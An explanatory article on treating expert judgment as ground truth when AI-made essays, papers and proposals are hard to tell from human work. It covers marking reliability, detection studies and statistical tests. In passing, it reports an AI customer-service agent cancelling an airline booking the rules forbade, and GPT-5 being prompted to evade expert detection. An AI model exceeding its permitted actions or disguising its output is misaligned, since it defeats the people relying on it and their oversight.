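# Expert judges as ground truth when AI work cannot be told from human work

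## What does it mean to treat expert judgment as ground truth?

Expert evaluation means letting qualified people decide how good a piece of work is. Examiners mark essays, referees review scientific papers, juries award prizes, and professionals compare the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a colleague's work. The verdict often serves as *ground truth*, the answer that everyone treats as correct and that researchers use to score other answers, other judges or whole systems. People who rely on a verdict usually want to know more than whether the work is good, so verdicts have become harder to interpret now that AI systems produce essays, papers and poems that experts often fail to recognise as machine-made.

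A lot of work can be checked without an expert. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to checking records of AI behaviour, makes the usual distinction between file format, which a program can check, and harmfulness, quality and tone, which call for several human raters, who often disagree. In fields that depend on such judgments, there is no answer key, and the nearest substitute is an *expert judge*, a person qualified in the field who marks, ranks, accepts or rejects work.

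*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for trusting experts on an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who hold that expert intuition is sound where the field has regularities to learn and the expert has practised for a long time with feedback. Goldfarb and several co-authors work at Forum AI, a company that builds evaluation systems out of expert judgment, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The feedback condition is the harder one to meet. A doctor sometimes finds out that a diagnosis was wrong, but a referee who rejects a good paper may never hear of it again.

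### Four places where experts supply the answer

School examinations in England have perhaps the most literal ground truth. Before marking starts, senior examiners pick some candidates' answers and set a "definitive" mark for each. Exam boards then mix these answers in with the others each examiner marks, typically at about 5% of the total, without identifying them. Examiners whose marks differ too much from the definitive ones get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, used about 16 million of these comparisons, mostly from the summer of 2017, to estimate how likely a candidate was to get the grade that the definitive marks implied. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature, although in every qualification more than 95% of candidates could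 expect that grade or the one next to it. The exam regulator, Ofqual, describes marking as generally good and about as consistent as in other countries. But Rhead and colleagues concede that some answers may deserve more than one mark, and that where most examiners settle on a different mark, the definitive one may be wrong.

Peer review has no senior examiner to settle disagreements. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that went through the whole process. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, acknowledge in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that they had no ground truth for what the right papers were, so they could not check which committee was right.

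With prizes, the experts' consensus almost defines quality. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) describe the Nobel Prizes, the Fields Medals and the Academy Awards as versions of one procedure. Experts judge the work, and everyone accepts their combined verdict as the best assessment available at the time, though later generations may revise it. To test whether expertise matters, the researchers had 10 published poets and 106 students rate the creativity of 205 short science-fiction poems. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, which suggests that the result depends heavily on who judges.

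Researchers who rate AI output use the same method. In one collection of chest X-rays, five radiologists label each image, and the majority label becomes the ground truth for scoring everybody else. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, scored three other radiologists and several AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, in this way. Where the five agreed, the other radiologists matched the majority label about 95% of the time. Where the five split three to two, they matched it 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In spotting support devices, the human radiologists beat GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 by more than 22 points when the ground truth was certain, but lost to them by about 4 points when it was uncertain. The models did not improve on the harder images, but the human score dropped because there was less of a shared answer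 to match.

### Three claims that can rest on one mark

Suppose a student hands in an essay on the causes of the First World War and an examiner gives it 72 out of 100. The examiner has judged the text, so the most direct conclusion is a *claim about the work*, that the essay is good. The university also makes a *claim about the author*, that the student can weigh evidence and build an argument. If an AI system wrote the essay, a developer might also want to make a *claim about the AI system*, that it can do such work as well as an expert.

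Now suppose an AI system did write the essay, and the student added only a name. The argument still holds together and the evidence fits, so 72 is still the right mark for the essay. The mark is wrong as a claim about the student, who may not know when the war began. It is also weak evidence of what the AI system can do, because it covers a single essay, perhaps the best of several drafts, on a question people have written a lot about, with no expert's essay for comparison.

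Psychologists who study testing distinguished between the first two claims in the 1990s. *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* (Messick, 1992) separates assessing a performance in itself from using it to assess competence. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) gives the example of student portfolios, from which teachers infer both the quality of the pieces inside and the student's knowledge and skills. In this view, both inferences have to meet standards of *validity*, which is how far a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it.

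On this definition, validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a test, not to the test itself. The idea goes back to Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A single test can support some inferences and not others, so we can't say whether essay marking is valid until we specify the conclusion being drawn from it.

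Cronbach and Meehl also warned against treating the expert as the final standard. They wrote about traits such as anxiety or rigidity, for which nobody has a fully adequate outside measure. In their example, a psychologist tries to validate a test of "compulsive rigidity" by comparing it with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The test might sample the trait just as well as the blotter incident does, and there is no reason to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the truth against which the test is judged.

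An expert standard can also be temporary. Early intelligence tests gained acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. Once other evidence had built up, psychologists sided with the test when the two disagreed. The thermometer replaced the human sense of hot and cold as the standard for temperature in much the same way. So treating expert judgment as ground truth is a provisional decision that is reasonable while no better standard exists.

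### What goes into a score

A simple model helps to show where a verdict can go astray:

score = quality of the work + presentation + the judge's severity + noise

A judge's score reflects quality, presentation, severity and noise. Quality is whatever the evaluation is supposed to capture. Presentation covers features that impress a judge without being part of that quality, such as fluent prose around a weak argument. For a poem, fluency may well be the quality being judged, so the boundary depends on the task. Severity is a judge's habit of marking everyone high or low. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, the poets gave an average of 3.1 and the students gave 4.5. Noise is everything else that affects the score, including a judge's taste for a particular piece and day-to-day variation in their scoring.

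Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model similar to this one to about 6,000 NeurIPS review scores. It has one term for what all reviewers of a paper share (variance 1.28), one for each reviewer's severity (0.24), and a subjective remainder (1.27). Once the chairs subtract severity, the shared term accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 50%, of the remaining variation. That share serves as an *intraclass correlation*, the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works rather than from the judges or from noise. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimates a similar quantity for ICLR, another big machine learning conference, with yearly values between 0.38 and 0.58 from 2017 to 2025.

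Adding judges helps with differences in severity and with noise, which tend to cancel out in an average, but not with the effect of presentation. If smooth writing raises every reviewer's score by the same amount, a model like this one counts the increase as quality. Huang has a related problem, because the ICLR scores date from after the reviewers had seen one another's opinions and moved closer together, and the model counts that convergence as quality too.

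### How much judges agree

*Reliability* is how far judges agree with one another, or with their own judgments on another day. For marks on a scale, it can be measured by the intraclass correlation. For verdicts such as accept and reject, it can be measured by the percentage of cases on which two judges agree, but this overstates their reliability whenever most of the work fails.

Two judges who each read the same 400 papers and accept 25% of them could agree on 75% of the papers and still be only 12.5 percentage points above chance. If each picked 100 papers at random, both would accept a given paper with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and both would reject it with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so they would agree on 62.5% of the papers on average.

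| | Actual papers | Papers if both judges pick at random |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 50 | 25 |
| Both reject | 250 | 225 |
| They disagree | 100 | 150 |

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.33

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two NeurIPS committees agreed on 123 of 166 papers, or 74%, and their kappa is about 0.33, as in the worked case. Each committee would have rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

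Referees often disagree even about which of two papers is better. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) draws on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. Excluding ties, when one reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer agreed on the order 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Agreement can be much higher when the judges share detailed instructions. Goldfarb and colleagues gave experts written standards for rating the sources and neutrality of AI answers about the news, and measured agreement of 0.69 to 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. Some of that gain presumably comes from narrowing the question, so that the experts apply a rule instead of their own sense of what is good.

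### Agreement without correctness

Judgments can be highly reliable and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers by their number of references, and so agree closely but choose badly. The poetry study provides a real example. The averaged judgments of the 106 students were more reliable than those of the 10 poets, at 0.94 against 0.83, but only because there were more students. Corrected to panels of ten, the figures are 0.58 and 0.80. A large enough group of students therefore produces a steady ranking of the poems, but that ranking bears little resemblance to the poets'.

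AI judges can be extremely consistent and still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), an AI model judged 2,160 customer-service conversations handled by other AI systems, and its verdicts were compared with an answer key. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the key 56.2% of the time. It passed one conversation that ended politely even though the AI agent had cancelled an airline booking that the rules did not allow it to cancel. *APRES* (2026), a paper on an AI system for revising and evaluating manuscripts, reports that committees of AI reviewers are more consistent than human ones, but consistency alone does not show that their reviews are more accurate. The same caution applies to human experts. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that two AI models with a kappa of 0.77 could still agree on the wrong label,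 but also argues that human annotators would only have introduced different biases.

### The link from the work to the person

Messick calls anything that moves a score for reasons unrelated to the attribute of interest "construct-irrelevant variance". One kind is irrelevant easiness, as when a musician taking a sight-reading test happens to be given a piece they have practised for years. The playing is good, but the score overstates the musician's sight-reading ability. An AI system writing a student's essay is an extreme case. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of milder cases, where AI raises people's scores through superficial fluency or sheer length. Such gains would not show that the people had become more capable.

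Examiners could mostly ignore this threat because they assumed, usually without needing to say so, that the quality of the work someone submitted was evidence of their skill. Ghostwriters and plagiarists existed, but someone who could not write a good essay would have found it hard to get one.

How reliably a strong essay indicates skill depends on how rarely unskilled students produce one. In an invented example, half of a class has the skill. Skilled students hand in a strong essay 60% of the time, and unskilled students do so 5% of the time. A strong essay then comes from a skilled student in 92% of cases (0.30 out of 0.325). If an AI system raises the unskilled students' rate to 50% and nothing else changes, the figure falls to 55%, barely above the 50% that the university could have assumed before anyone read the essay. This drop can occur even when the examiner's marks are equally accurate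 with and without the AI system.

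## How often can experts recognise AI work?

A strong essay loses its value as evidence of skill only if examiners can't tell which essays an AI wrote. If they could, they would set those aside, and the remaining strong essays would be as good a sign of skill as before.

Researchers can study the ability to recognise AI work more easily than the ability to judge quality, because they usually know the origin of the texts they put together. The *origin* of a work is whether a person, an AI system or both made it. *Detection accuracy* is the share of works whose origin a judge names correctly. Guessing gives 50% on average when half of the works came from AI and the only possible answers are "human" and "AI".

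A single accuracy figure can mislead, because a judge who calls every text AI gets all of the AI texts right. It helps to compare how often the judge says "AI" about AI texts and about human texts. If the two rates are equal, the judge's answers don't help distinguish AI texts from human ones.

### A review of 30 studies

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), Ramos reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. A search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, returned 22,541 records. Ramos screened them in order of relevance and stopped at 1,200 because the last 100 included no suitable studies. Of the 44 studies that seemed suitable at first, Ramos excluded 14 after reading them in full, some because they gave no usable accuracy figure and others because their participants had not tried to identify AI-generated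 work.

Ramos grouped the studies by their authors' conclusions rather than computing a pooled average, because the studies differed too much in design, material, participants and outcomes. In 17 studies, with 2,285 participants, the authors doubted that people did better than chance, and accuracy ranged from 28% to 67%. In six studies, with 916 participants, the authors concluded that people did better than chance, and accuracy ranged from 61% to 100%. In the other seven, the authors took no clear position.

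That count makes the evidence look more one-sided than it is. Whether researchers can rule out guessing depends on both how many people they test and how well those people do. In one of the 17 studies, six people judged half-marathon training plans and got 67% right, while in one of the six positive studies, 250 adults got only 61% right on pictures of faces.

The confidence intervals have a related problem. Ramos calculated them from the number of people in each study, because most studies did not report each person's results. Two admissions raters who each judged 100 personal statements, and got about 98% right, therefore count as a sample of two. The same formula gives them an interval of about 33% to 100%, so one of the strongest results in the review does not count as better than chance. Treating all 200 judgments as independent would give an interval of about 95% to 99%. That is too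 narrow to predict how other raters would do, but these two clearly did better than chance.

For texts that readers use to judge the author's competence, such as personal statements, essays and manuscripts, Ramos reports an average accuracy of 58% across seven studies with 178 judges, weighted by sample size. Two of these studies supplied 123 of the judges. One used 63 university lecturers, and the other used 60 trainee teachers, who got 49.9% right on school essays. The two admissions raters account for about 1% of the weight. The average fairly describes the people who happened to take part, but it is a poor estimate of how accurate a well-chosen judge can be.

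Ramos also acknowledges that Scopus may miss work in computer science, where much of this research appears, and that more than 21,000 records were not screened.

### Experts who did little better than guessing

Several of the panels were made up of people who make such judgments in their work. In one study that Ramos includes, 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons read full manuscripts of about 2,500 words and correctly identified whether a human or AI had written them 54% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence as Author* (Sharma, 2025) describes a similar result from ear, nose and throat medicine, where most reviewers failed to notice that GPT-4o had written an entire manuscript.

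Admissions readers at medical schools did about as badly. *Death of the Personal Statement* (Vaccaro, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used applicants' statements from 2019, before AI chatbots were available, and statements ChatGPT wrote from summaries of them. Seventeen readers completed 325 evaluations and got the origin right 56% of the time. They also gave the AI statements higher marks, averaging 5.02 against 4.67 on a seven-point scale. Readers were more likely to attribute a statement to a human if they had scored it highly, which leads to errors when the AI statements are better.

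Fiedler and Döpke (2025), in *Do humans identify AI-generated text better than machines?*, tested 63 lecturers in engineering, economics and social sciences at a German university of applied sciences. The lecturers read excerpts of 200 to 300 words in the style of student theses or professional academic writing. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. When the AI system imitated professional writing, fewer than 20% of the lecturers classified the text correctly. A result so far below chance means that the lecturers noticed a difference but misinterpreted it, presumably by taking polished prose as a sign of a professional writer.

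In *DEDICAITE*, a larger test, 295 university teachers did somewhat better, classifying about 65% of texts correctly. They too were better with human texts (72%) than with ChatGPT texts (58%).

Most of these tests used models from 2023 to 2025, but *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) used newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote abstracts for 15 published urology studies, working from the body of each paper. Eight urologists, seven of them still in specialist training, read these 45 abstracts and the 15 published ones. Leaving out the few "unsure" answers, they recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones.

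The urologists labelled about 49% of the AI abstracts and about 38% of the human ones as AI, a gap of roughly 12 percentage points. The gap was 19 points for GPT-5.5, 13 for Gemini and only 2 for Claude, so the urologists could hardly tell Claude's abstracts from human ones. GPT-5.5's abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as any others, which may have made them easier to recognise.

Urologists who felt confident were right no more often than the others, so an editor could not have relied on their confidence. They agreed on which abstracts came from AI about as often as chance would predict (multi-judge kappa = −0.009). Agreement is a useful check because each text has only one true origin, so judges who can recognise it must agree most of the time.

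The panel was small, and leaving out one urologist changed whether the results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini differed significantly from those for human abstracts. But Hack and colleagues also report a nearly identical study in otolaryngology, with 20 clinicians and four models, in which overall accuracy was 44.7%. In both studies, Claude's abstracts were among those that readers most often mistook for human work.

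### Readers who are nearly always right

Some people are very good at recognising AI writing. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times*, and the other half were AI versions with the same titles and subtitles.

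Of the first 60 articles, four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing labelled about 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones. Five readers who often used AI to write or edit labelled about 93% of the AI articles as AI, and about 3% of the human ones. These five then read another 240 articles, including some from the newer model o1-pro and some that the researchers had paraphrased or otherwise disguised. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles. The five had received no training, and nobody told them which of their answers were right.

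The experts were less accurate individually than as a group. Across the 300 articles, they caught 87% of the AI texts on average and wrongly flagged 6% of the human ones. One expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, so she or he caught only 17% of the undisguised o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones.

The vote made up for such failures. The readers were right about 91% of the time on average, and if five such readers made mistakes independently, the majority would be wrong on about 2 articles in 300. Voting helps weak judges much less. Five independent readers with the admissions panel's 56% accuracy would reach only about 61% by majority.

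The researchers began with five readers, noticed that the only one who did well edited AI text every day, and then recruited four more with a similar background. All four also did well, so the first result was probably not luck. But the comparison between frequent and infrequent users includes only nine people, and it covers professionally edited American journalism, which is quite different from a student essay or a research paper.

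The two admissions raters in Ramos's review come from *Human or Machine?* (Goodman, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They read 50 statements by applicants to a physical therapy programme in 2021–22, mixed with 50 written by Google's Gemini, and classified 97% and 99% correctly. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.92, about what two raters this accurate would have if they never misjudged the same statement.

This is hard to reconcile with the medical school readers' 56%, since they were judging the same kind of document. Practice may explain the difference, as each of Goodman's raters saw 50 statements from a single model, whereas the medical school readers completed about 19 evaluations each. The prompts may also matter, since ChatGPT was given summaries of real applicants' lives and so had real experiences to write about.

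In *Assessing the applicability of artificial intelligence*, Asiri, Alhazmi and Mehta (2025) found that ten orthodontic experts recognised 68% of abstracts rewritten by ChatGPT and 86% of those written by humans.

### Four physicists and 32 proposals

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with research proposals. It gives the fullest picture of what experts do when they try to recognise AI work, because it also records their reasons and quality scores. The experiment used eight real projects, such as a search for galaxies whose bright centres are fading. For each, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic supplied a title, a background paragraph and a goal, then wrote a one-page plan.

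Students from outside the specialty gave the same material to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, using a fixed prompt, and kept the first answer. The study then had 8 human plans and 24 AI plans, all on the same template. To remove easy clues, the researchers had ChatGPT correct the spelling and grammar of the human plans.

Four faculty members or senior postdocs, all co-authors of the paper, then read all 32 plans. Nobody told them how many plans came from AI. They guessed each plan's origin, then scored it from 1 to 5 for clarity, methods, resources and feasibility.

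The four physicists recognised 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. Overall they were right about 77% of the time, with individual accuracy ranging from 59% to 88%. Calling every plan AI would have been right 75% of the time, but it would have mislabelled all of the human plans, while the physicists mislabelled only 28% of them.

The physicists suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", had five tidy steps, cited nothing, set round-number deadlines or used machine learning buzzwords. They suspected a human when it cited work by author and year, used "we", contained odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs", or hinted at a particular institute. They did not apply these clues consistently, and often disagreed about whether a feature pointed to a human or to AI. One physicist guessed "AI" for a plan only because they had "already selected two humans".

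The reviewers could usually tell the plans apart, but they did not prefer either kind. The human plans averaged 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. DeepSeek's plans averaged highest, at 3.74, and ChatGPT's lowest, at 3.25. The human plans scored highest, by a small margin, for choosing methods that suited the goal (3.72), but DeepSeek's scored much higher on clarity (4.16 against 3.69). The reviewers often disagreed with one another, so small differences in these averages mean little.

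The human plan beat the average AI plan in five of the eight projects. The AI plans were well ahead mainly where the human plan was weak, as in one project on black holes where the human plan scored 2.4. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the lead is the AI score minus the human score. Even so, the comparison depends on how much effort eight people put into their one-page plans.

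The researchers later gave the same task to two stronger AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5. Both correctly identified the origin of all 32 plans, citing many of the clues the physicists mentioned. They also scored the AI plans almost a point higher than the human ones (4.47 against 3.59 for Claude, and 4.41 against 3.47 for ChatGPT).

Thirty-two plans are too few to establish how reliably these models detect AI work, but the results show that the text contained enough information to tell AI work from human work in every case. Larger tests support this. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), current models correctly named the source of both the prose and the ideas for 91% of texts, compared with 27% for GPT-4o. Experts who fail to recognise AI work are therefore often missing evidence that is in the text.

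| Judges | Material | Said "AI" about AI works | Said "AI" about human works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five frequent AI users, average (Russell and colleagues) | Articles | 87% | 6% |
| Four physicists (Liu and colleagues) | One-page proposals | 79% | 28% |
| Ten orthodontic experts (Asiri and colleagues) | Abstracts | 68% | 14% |
| 63 lecturers (Fiedler and Döpke) | Thesis excerpts | 57% | 36% |
| Four infrequent AI users (Russell and colleagues) | Articles | 57% | 52% |
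| Eight urologists (Hack and colleagues) | Abstracts | 49% | 38% |

### Why the results differ

Experience with AI text is the best-supported explanation, because Russell and colleagues compared frequent and infrequent AI users on the same articles. The infrequent users mistook any fancy word or neutral tone for a sign of AI, and expected humans to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI, when in fact humans make more. The frequent users knew which words and sentence patterns the models overused. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%.

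Brief instruction does not seem to be a substitute. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%, though on text from the much older GPT-3. In *DEDICAITE*, asking teachers to look at specific features of the text made no significant difference overall (66% against 63.8%). It did help teachers outside the humanities (75% against 59%), so it is unlikely to have helped those in the humanities.

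Recognising AI writing is a separate skill from knowing the subject. The five best readers in the study by Russell and colleagues were writers and editors without special knowledge of the topics. Makiev, Asimakidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on Distinguishing ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Orthopaedic Abstracts by Reviewers*, gave 21 abstracts to seven people. The orthopaedic professors got 31.7% right and the trainees 34.9%, while the one reviewer from outside orthopaedics got 76.2%. A single reviewer is weak evidence that outsiders do better, but the professors' result shows that knowing a field well does not keep a reader from being fooled.

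Teaching experience does not help much either. In *Do teachers spot AI?*, neither 89 novice teachers nor 200 experienced ones could identify ChatGPT's texts among student essays, though there were some signs that the experienced teachers judged more accurately. Both groups were overconfident.

Subject knowledge can still help a little. It takes a physicist to notice that a proposed method makes no sense, or that a passing reference suggests the writer is from a specific institute. In *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, seven of 13 specialists identified the AI abstract on a familiar topic, but only four did so on the least familiar one. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people. As a group, the participants could not tell human from AI writing, but those who rated their own expertise higher were more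 accurate (a correlation of 0.35). Accuracy fell after about 30 texts, which the researchers attributed to fatigue.

Judges may be much more accurate when they are warned that AI could be involved. In one study in Ramos's review, 21 women held typed conversations with a partner who was sometimes a person and sometimes an AI system. Their accuracy was 85% when the researchers had mentioned that the partner might be an AI system and 52% when they had not. In most of the expert studies, the judges knew to look for AI work because naming the origin was part of the task. An examiner marking ordinary scripts gets no such warning, so probably misses more AI work than the judges in those studies did.

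Experts do not always do better with longer texts. The veterinary specialists improved to about two correct answers in three when they also saw an introduction and a reference list. But the surgeons got only 54% right with 2,500 words, while the frequent AI users rarely needed more than a page or two. Extra text seems to help mainly when readers know what to look for, or when it contains something they can check, such as references.

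The effects of style and model choice are harder to separate. Russell and colleagues wrote instructions for o1-pro based on the clues their readers had described, and four of the five readers still caught at least 87% of the resulting articles. The urologists, however, did far worse with Claude's abstracts than with GPT-5.5's, although both models received the same prompt. Results for medical abstracts may be so poor because strict conventions leave human authors little room for a personal style. The frequent AI users have the best record, but they were tested on models from 2024, and familiarity with one model's writing may not help readers recognise that of its successors. One of the five readers caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of Claude's, apparently because they relied on a vocabulary list that did not fit Claude's writing.

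Even a good judge's verdict of "AI" is less reliable when a smaller share of the work comes from AI. Three quarters of the 32 physics proposals came from AI, and the physicists were correct in about 89% of the cases where they called a proposal AI. If a reader with the same skill judged 100 essays, 10 of them from AI, the reader would flag about 8 of the AI essays and 25 of the human ones, so about three in four of the flagged essays would be human work.

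## If judges cannot tell the difference, is there none?

AI work and human work can differ even when experts do no better than guessing at which is which. The experts may have missed the differences, or the differences may be too small to show up in one person's answers.

Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) examined this possibility in *Human or Machine? Assessing AI's Ability to Generate Game-Theory Questions*. They collected about 150 problems from undergraduate courses in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, at five American universities. They also had GPT-5 write more than 100 problems with each of two prompts. In the short prompt, they listed the topics and asked for original questions. In the long, 277-line prompt, they told GPT-5 that an expert would try to pick out the AI problems and that escaping detection was "of paramount importance". They then kept 90 problems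 from each of the three sources.

The problems look much alike. In one of the professors' problems, students work out in five steps how much two rivals should bid in a sealed auction. In one of GPT-5's, two towns set road tolls, and students compare the tolls the towns would choose separately with the tolls that would earn them the most together. Another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, rewrote every problem in a uniform style and wrote all the solutions.

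The judges were 35 economics PhD students and 32 undergraduates who had taken game theory. Each classified 40 problems, drawn from a pool of 90 human and 90 AI ones, and earned 50 cents per correct answer. Their average accuracy was 50.9%. They labelled 45% of the AI problems as AI, but also 43% of the human ones. The best judge got 70% right and the worst 30%, about the range expected if all 67 had guessed at random.

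### What 40 answers can show

A judge who classifies 40 problems needs 26 correct answers to beat chance at the usual 5% level (one-sided), since someone who guesses gets 26 or more about 4% of the time. A judge with a real but weak ability, who is right 53% of the time in the long run, reaches 26 only about 9% of the time. Even a judge who is right 60% of the time in the long run reaches it less than a third of the time.

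A test's *power* is its probability of detecting a difference that exists, and it grows with the number of answers. If the 67 judges' 2,680 answers were independent and their true accuracy was 53%, a test on all the answers would detect the difference from chance more than 90% of the time. A test on one judge with the same accuracy would need about 1,700 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

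The failure of individual judges to beat chance is weak evidence that they had no ability to tell the difference. Many detection studies have the same weakness. Of the 30 in Ramos's review, 12 had 21 judges or fewer.

### The randomisation test

Golub and colleagues therefore pooled all the answers. Their test works as follows:

1. Assume that GPT-5 and the professors draw their problems from the same distribution, so that any given problem is as likely to come from one as from the other. The labels "human" and "AI" are then arbitrary.
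2. Keep every answer as the judges gave it, and compute the share that match the true labels. This was 50.9%.
3. Shuffle the labels among the problems, keeping the number of each label the same, and compute the share of the same answers that match the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the true labels.

With three human and three AI problems, for instance, there are 20 ways to assign the labels. If a judge classifies all six correctly, their answers match only one of the 20 exactly, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. The test does not require anyone to define a good problem. It also accounts for several judges seeing the same problem, because each shuffle changes that problem's label for all of them at once.

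For the full set of answers, the reported p-value is 0.014, which would normally count as good evidence that the two distributions differ. That is odd, because 50.9% of 2,680 is only 24 correct answers more than half. An ordinary binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.18, meaning that guessing would do at least this well about 18% of the time.

The discrepancy comes from the shuffles. If half of the labels are "human", any answer matches its shuffled label half of the time, even if the judge always answers "human". The shuffled accuracies should therefore centre on 50%, but in the paper they centre on 48.8%, so few of them reached 50.9%.

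The likeliest cause is an imbalance in the pool. Counting a problem with its solution and the same problem without it as two versions, the pool has 450 versions. Only 180 of them are human, because the same 90 human problems with solutions served as the comparison for both prompts. Shuffling across the whole pool would make 40% of the labels human. The judges answered "human" about 56% of the time, so their answers would match the shuffled labels at a rate of

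0.40 × 0.56 + 0.60 × 0.44 = 0.488

This matches the reported centre exactly. But about half of the problems the judges actually saw came from humans, which gave the true labels a 1.2-point advantage unrelated to recognising AI work.

The other reported results fit this explanation. In the table, the last column treats the answers as independent and compares them with 50%.

| Answers included | Number | Accuracy | Reported p | p against 50% |
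|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt, with solutions | 1,000 | 51.9% | 0.105 | 0.11 |
| Short prompt, with solutions | 760 | 50.3% | 0.488 | 0.43 |
| Long prompt, without solutions | 920 | 50.3% | 0.404 | 0.43 |
| Long prompt, with and without solutions | 1,920 | 51.1% | 0.140 | 0.17 |
| Both prompts, with solutions | 1,760 | 51.2% | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| All answers | 2,680 | 50.9% | 0.014 | 0.18 |
| Both prompts, with solutions, medium or high confidence | 920 | 53.4% | 0.0006 | 0.02 |

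The two columns roughly agree except when the test combines both prompts, where the AI versions outnumber the human ones. Two p-values as weak as 0.105 and 0.488 should not combine into 0.002.

The last row has the best evidence that the judges noticed anything. When judges saw solutions and felt at least moderately confident, they were right 53.4% of the time. Guessing would do that well about 2% of the time. Golub and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from the solutions, because confident judges who saw no solutions were right 50.0% of the time. This is plausible but not well established. The last row is one of several subgroups they tested, and a gap of 3.4 points between groups of this size would occur by chance about one time in five.

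### What a simple classifier found

A statistical classifier provides better evidence that the problems differ. Golub and colleagues trained it on nine measurable features, such as the number of words, equations and sub-questions. They used four fifths of the problems for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this until each fifth had been tested. The classifier correctly classified 70.0% of problems when the AI ones came from the long prompt and 66.7% when they came from the short one. Guessing would almost never do that well on 180 problems.

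The most consistent clue was the length of the solution relative to the length of the problem. The ratio averaged 2.27 for the professors' problems, 1.96 for the short prompt's and 1.66 for the long prompt's. Golub and colleagues take this to mean that professors write problems that require more reasoning for the amount of set-up. GPT-5's problems did not require less work, but they took longer to set up. The solutions were about equally long, at 293 words for the professors' problems and 299 for the long prompt's, but the professors used 149 words to state a problem, against 188 for the long prompt.

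Asking GPT-5 to avoid detection did not help and may have backfired, since the long prompt's problems were further from the human ones on this measure. The researchers also caution that the classifier learned patterns that these particular prompts produced and that a different prompt could easily remove. The classifier's success still shows that the two sets of problems differed, even though the judges' accuracy was close to chance.

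### Failing to find a difference and showing equivalence

If a test finds no significant difference, there may be no difference worth caring about, or the study may have been too small to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing to tell these cases apart. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, had already made the method accessible to psychologists. No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but researchers can decide how small a difference must be not to matter, and test whether the true difference is that small.

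The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the upper limit and the other to rule out one below the lower limit. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls between the limits.

If all 2,680 game theory answers are treated as independent, the 90% interval for accuracy is about 49.3% to 52.5%, which is enough to conclude that these judges were, on average, within three points of chance. A single judge who got 20 out of 40 right has an interval of about 37% to 63%, and so could still be considerably skilled.

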